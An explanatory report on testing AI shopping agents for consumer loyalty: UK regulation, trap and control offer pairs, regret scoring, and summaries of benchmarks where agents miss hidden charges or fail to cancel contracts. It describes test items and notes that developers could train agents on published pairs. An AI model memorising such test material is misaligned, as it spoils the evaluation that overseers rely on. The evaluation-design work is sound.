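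Existing law has already had some effect. Before Muse's British launch, the CMA discussed customers' statutory rights with Meta, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA also expects terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. According to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), the CMA has opened 20 investigations in the 18 months since it gained new powers. Since April it has imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered over £2.3 million in redress.

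But that approach depends on companies talking to regulators, or on someone noticing the harm. In a November letter to ministers, the four regulators set out what they expect of firms launching agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint in the letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (MLex, 2026) reports that the DRCF had acknowledged in April that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control.

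The case for a new duty therefore seems stronger in the United States, which has no general federal law on agents and gives online buyers weaker cancellation rights. In Britain, a duty of loyalty would add most where an operator earns money from the sellers it ranks. A strict version might end free services funded by commission, and customers who won't pay for an agent could then go back to choosing the lowest headline price themselves.

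A ban on conflicts of interest wouldn't have stopped the loyal agent from choosing Provider A. A duty to act in the customer's best interests might have, but only if the law made the operator find out what those interests were, for instance by asking whether she expected to move.

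## Testing whether an agent falls for hidden terms

A law requiring agents to act in their customers' best interests would be hard to enforce without a way to check whether they do. An agent's instructions are weak evidence, because a model told to consider the total cost may still sign with Provider A. A developer, regulator or consumer group could get better evidence by giving the agent pairs of invented offers and checking whether it picks the offer in each pair that they already know is better for the customer.

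### Building the pairs

In a control pair, the offer with the lower headline price is the better one. Suppose a customer wants a year of boiler cover, which pays for repairs to her heating. Plan X costs £160 and Plan Y costs £200, and they are otherwise identical. An agent that picks Y costs her £40.

Adding a term to X that costs this customer £120 turns the control into a trap pair. X's headline price is still £160, but she will pay £280 in total, £80 more than with Y. The table gives one such term from each of the four groups that headline prices omit.

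| Term added to Plan X | Fact about the customer | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| £20 a month extra from month seven | She needs cover all year | 6 × £20 = £120 |
| £60 for each engineer's visit | Her boiler needs two visits a year | 2 × £60 = £120 |
| £120 fee for leaving within two years | She is moving house after one year | £120 |
| No cover for the pump | Her pump has a 30% chance of failing, and a new one costs £400 | 30% × £400 = £120 |

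Each trap should contain only one of these terms, so that a failure shows which one the agent missed. *Preference Is Not Permission* mostly follows this rule in its purchase scenarios. One scenario combines a suspiciously low price with an unrated seller, so another uses an ordinary price to test the unrated seller separately.

The tester then places the term in the listing, a numbered clause or an appendix, the three places sellers could use in Huang and Xiao's simulation. The tester also varies the request between "find me the cheapest plan" and "find me the best plan for me". Four terms, three places and two requests make 24 versions of the trap, or 48 if each is also run with the offers in reverse order.

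The pattern of failures helps locate the fault. An agent that fails only when the term is in the appendix probably isn't reading far enough. An agent that passes when asked for "best for me" but fails when asked for "cheapest" can find the term but doesn't count it, so its builder should change how the agent interprets the request. The agent also needs to be able to get the facts about the customer from her records or by asking her. Some people would accept X as the right answer to "cheapest" when the only difference is the pump, so the tester should report those cases separately.

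A good control looks like a trap, but the offer is one the agent should accept. For example, if the customer's pump is new and under guarantee, she doesn't need the pump cover that X leaves out, and X is again £40 cheaper. An agent that rejects every plan with an exclusion would fail this control. Huang and colleagues included a similar case in their tests of loyalty. A renters' insurance policy met all four of the customer's requirements, so the correct choice was to buy it, but misleading material recommended asking the insurer for more checks first.

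### Scoring by regret

The score is the agent's mean regret:

mean regret = total extra cost of the agent's choices ÷ number of pairs

Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 traps, with a regret of £80 each, and 10 of 100 controls, with a regret of £40 each. Its mean regret is (£2,400 + £400) ÷ 200 = £14. If the 200 pairs are independent, the margin of error is about £4.

Two simple rules show why the controls matter. One always picks the lower headline price and the other always picks the higher. The second passes every trap, so a test without controls would give it a perfect score.

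| Agent | Half the pairs are traps | One pair in five is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent above | £14 | £8 |
| Always picks the lower headline price | £40 | £16 |
| Always picks the higher headline price | £20 | £32 |

The last column shows that the mix of pairs can change which rule looks better. The tester should therefore publish the results for traps and controls separately, so anyone can weight them by how common traps are in a given market.

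Counting correct answers would miss how much the mistakes cost. Both simple rules are right half the time when half the pairs are traps, but one costs the customer twice as much as the other. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives a starker example with three options worth 100, 99 and nothing. A buyer that picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets 90 on average, while a buyer that picks the best 80% of the time and the second-best otherwise gets 99.8.

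An agent can also ask a question or decline both offers. If it asks, the tester gives a prepared answer and adds perhaps £2 to the score for the customer's effort. If it declines, the score should include what going without would cost her, such as the expected cost of repairs.

### Testing what happens after signing

A second stage checks whether the agent follows up before a price rise. The agent signs the customer up to the broadband deal that costs £20 a month for a year and £45 afterwards, and the tester moves the simulated clock to month 11. The agent then starts a new session with only the notes and calendar entries it made for itself, and no other reminder about the price rise.

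At the earlier figures, each month of delay costs the customer £17, and never switching costs £204 over the second year. An agent that switches on time in eight of ten runs, two months late in one and never in the other costs the customer an average of about £24 per run. This stage also needs controls, such as a contract that the customer should keep because every rival has become more expensive.

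The tester should record each step of a cancellation, because the agent may not get permission, may not try or may try and fail. In Huang and Xiao's measurements, assistants got permission to cancel for 90% of bookings, tried to cancel two-thirds of those and succeeded in 94% of attempts, so the most common failure was not trying.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) includes a small test of renewal advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended keeping a newspaper subscription in 27 of 30 runs. Claude's reasons included advertisements offering discounts. A matching case in which the customer should clearly cancel would help separate good advice from a habit of recommending renewal.

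### How agents choose when the terms are visible

Most experiments on shopping agents use ordinary products with every price on display, and the agents still make mistakes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave agents a simulated shop page with eight products. In one test the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was only 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts about 9% of the time. The agents missed a 10% discount much less often.

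Those failure rates correspond to small losses. Missing a 1% discount on a £200 plan costs £2, so an agent that fails 63% of the time has a mean regret of £1.26. A trap test should therefore use hidden charges of several sizes.

Position on the page had a larger effect than a small discount. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product near the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain list of data. If Plan X always came first in a trap test, an agent that preferred the first offer would look like one that fell for low headline prices.

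Labels also affected selection. For a product that Gemini 2.5 Flash would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the selection rate to 43%, and a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8%. A badge like "Overall Pick" could outweigh a term that a comparison agent has read correctly.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared how agents and people choose between two products. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and gave the same pairs to 30 people. A lower price made people about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a difference that could be due to chance. For 13 of the models, a lower price raised the likelihood by 15 to 34 points.

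When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user was "on a tight budget", price dominated their choices and they largely ignored customer ratings. Other stated preferences had the same all-or-nothing effect, which is a good reason to test both "cheapest" and "best for me" requests.

Agents also tended to avoid a product if a line under its name warned that it couldn't be returned. These trials didn't test whether the agents would have found the same term in an appendix.

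### Putting a price on a seller's influence

A simple choice test can show that a sales message works, but often can't show how strongly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured that strength in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent.

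When prices were equal, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". It still chose them more than half the time until they cost about 13% more, or $17 on a $130 pair. It also chose headphones with a neutral factual sentence nearly every time at equal prices, but that preference lasted only until they cost 2% more. An auditor who tested only at equal prices would have thought the two sentences equally persuasive.

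The full study covered 113,472 trials, seven models, and two kinds of product (headphones and coffee machines). The table shows some of the headphone results.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
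| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

The last row compares two ways of stating the same fact, so GPT-4o would pay 22% more for better wording alone. An expert recommendation might carry real information, so some premium for it could be reasonable.

The method matters more than the figures. The percentages are rough because each condition used only six pairs of products, and rewording the task moved the larger values by up to 8 percentage points. The models also aren't directly comparable, since a model whose choices barely depend on price will have a high price-equivalent for any sentence that makes it favor a product. Most of the models are also old.

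A tester can measure how much weight an agent gives a hidden charge. Suppose Plan X's headline price is £40 below Plan Y's, but X has an extra charge. An agent that counts the charge in full should switch to Y once the charge exceeds £40. The tester can raise the charge until the agent chooses each plan half the time. If that happens at £40 when the charge is in the listing but at £100 when it is in the appendix, the agent treats a pound in the appendix as if it were worth 40p. If the agent never switches, however large the charge in the appendix, it probably hasn't read the appendix.

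### The closest tests to hidden contract terms

No one appears to have published a test of the current leading models on contracts with hidden terms. The two closest tests are one of recent models on products whose prices appear late, and one of a single small model on contracts that disclose every term.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in nine simulated marketplaces, including shops for general goods, groceries and short-term lodging. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and drip pricing. The products and prices were identical in both, and one product was always best for the user. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version with sales techniques. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting,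 fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

In the general shop, drip pricing alone reduced Sol's success from 100% to 83.3%. The search results gave the true price of a basic product, but the price of the version the user had asked for appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs under drip pricing, and each time it chose the product whose full price appeared late. This setup is close to a trap pair in which the hidden term is one click away.

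With all eight sales techniques in use, more reasoning raised Sol's success in the general shop from 51.7% on the low setting to 90.0% on the high one. It didn't help in a catalogue of more than 2,000 products. There, Sol on the high setting succeeded in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the sales techniques, where it stopped each time on the first of 88 pages of results.

Li and colleagues asked for two qualities without ranking them, such as a light laptop with a long battery life. Sol still treated the quality mentioned first as more important in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The tester should therefore also swap the order of the customer's requirements.

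Li and colleagues then added software that had the model write down the user's requirements before browsing and let it check for missing facts before buying. Terra's success rate in the general shop rose from 11.7% to 66.7%. Giving Terra similar advice in a prompt raised it to only 30.0%. Because the surrounding software matters this much, a regulator should test the complete agent that customers use. A score for the model alone could overstate or understate how well that agent performs.

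Ning used contracts that looked more like phone or energy deals, with setup fees, usage allowances, credits and charges for extra use. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, which could buy from either of two sellers or from neither. Every contract stated all its terms, though some listed them in an awkward order or used units that needed converting.

| How the agent chose | Best choice | Average loss |
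|---|---|---|
| Read the contracts and reasoned briefly | 58% | 24.8 |
| Received the correct totals and chose | 69% | 13.2 |
| Wrote out the sums for a program to calculate and compare | 84% | 8.2 |

The losses are in the simulation's own currency. Even when given the correct totals, the model chose wrongly almost a third of the time, though it could do very little reasoning and had to weigh how much each service was worth. Letting a program do the arithmetic and make the final comparison worked best.

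The model could still give the program the wrong sums to calculate. In one case, it left charges out of both contracts, so the program calculated totals of 129 and 162 instead of 166.8 and 288. The program compared the wrong totals correctly and picked the worse contract, leaving the buyer with a gain of 60 when 121.2 was available. A tester who saves the sums as well as the final choice can tell this mistake from an arithmetic error.

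### Where such tests mislead

Differences in a test's design can look like effects of the rules being tested. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe how this happened in their simulation of hotel bookings. They tested whether two marketplace rules made buyers and sellers better off in total, and first found gains of 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 for three sizes of model. But the version with the rules also used a different format for offers and a better procedure for choosing between them. When they used the same format and procedure throughout, the results changed to 7.2, −13.9 and 23.8.

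A trap test could go wrong in the same way if the contracts with appendices were also longer, because the agent might fail due to the extra length rather than the term's placement. Ning avoided this problem by padding the shorter descriptions with neutral text. Testers can give every contract an appendix of the same length and change only where the important term appears.

Single runs are also unreliable. Zhu and Chang took the four customer profiles with the largest gains in the biggest model, whose gains averaged 229, and ran each three more times. The average fell to 37.6. Anyone who picks the most striking results from a noisy test should expect such a fall, so a tester shouldn't publicise an agent's worst failure without repeating it. Repeated runs of one pair don't count as new pairs, though, so a hundred runs on five contracts are evidence about only five contracts.

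Zhu and Chang's simulated sellers didn't behave as intended either. Sellers told more strongly to seek profit made less than those given the standard instructions, though this check covered only three customer profiles. Testing agents on fixed pairs of offers avoids the problem because it doesn't require a simulated seller.

If the agent being tested can ask the customer questions, it is harder to avoid using simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates two problems: simulated users behave differently from people, and automatic scores don't always match people's own judgement of success. The difference in behaviour can be large. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones from 2,790 sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared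 with 45% for the real ones. An agent that asks 15 questions might do well with simulated customers but lose most real ones by the fourth question.

A simulated customer can also give away the answer. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the simulated shopper knew the target product and sometimes supplied its exact name when the agent couldn't find it. In a trap test, a simulated customer who knows about the exit fee might mention unprompted that she is moving house. It is safer to write her answers in advance and reveal each one only if the agent asks.

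Simulators of human shoppers are improving. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), people compared records of real and simulated shopping trips and preferred the real ones 74% of the time with a new simulator and 98% with an older one. Simulated shops seem less of a problem than simulated customers. *ShopGym* (2026) found that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash had similar success rates on real online shops and on artificial copies of them. That test measured whether agents completed tasks, so it only indirectly supports using artificial shops to study hidden charges.

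Traps can also be too obvious. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) puts models in charge of an online business, where one supplier refuses all orders until the business pays ¥1,000 for a membership. GPT-5.5 turned down every such pitch, and almost no model paid. But the supplier asked for the fee openly in its first message, so passing that test is little evidence that a model would notice a £60 visit charge in an appendix.

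Even a well-designed set of fixed pairs doesn't show how sellers would respond to the agent. Ning calculated what might happen if sellers could tailor their prices and wording to each kind of buyer. In that case, the buyer with correct totals did better than the one with the calculating program, by 53 to 33, because sellers facing the program could profitably charge more. This reversal is uncertain, since repeating the analysis on resampled sets of contracts gave differences from −13 to +34. Still, the agent with the lowest regret in the test may not have the lowest once sellers have adapted to it.

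The tester should repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. The pairs should change as well, because developers could train an agent on published ones. A consumer group could publish its method and last year's pairs but keep this year's pairs secret.
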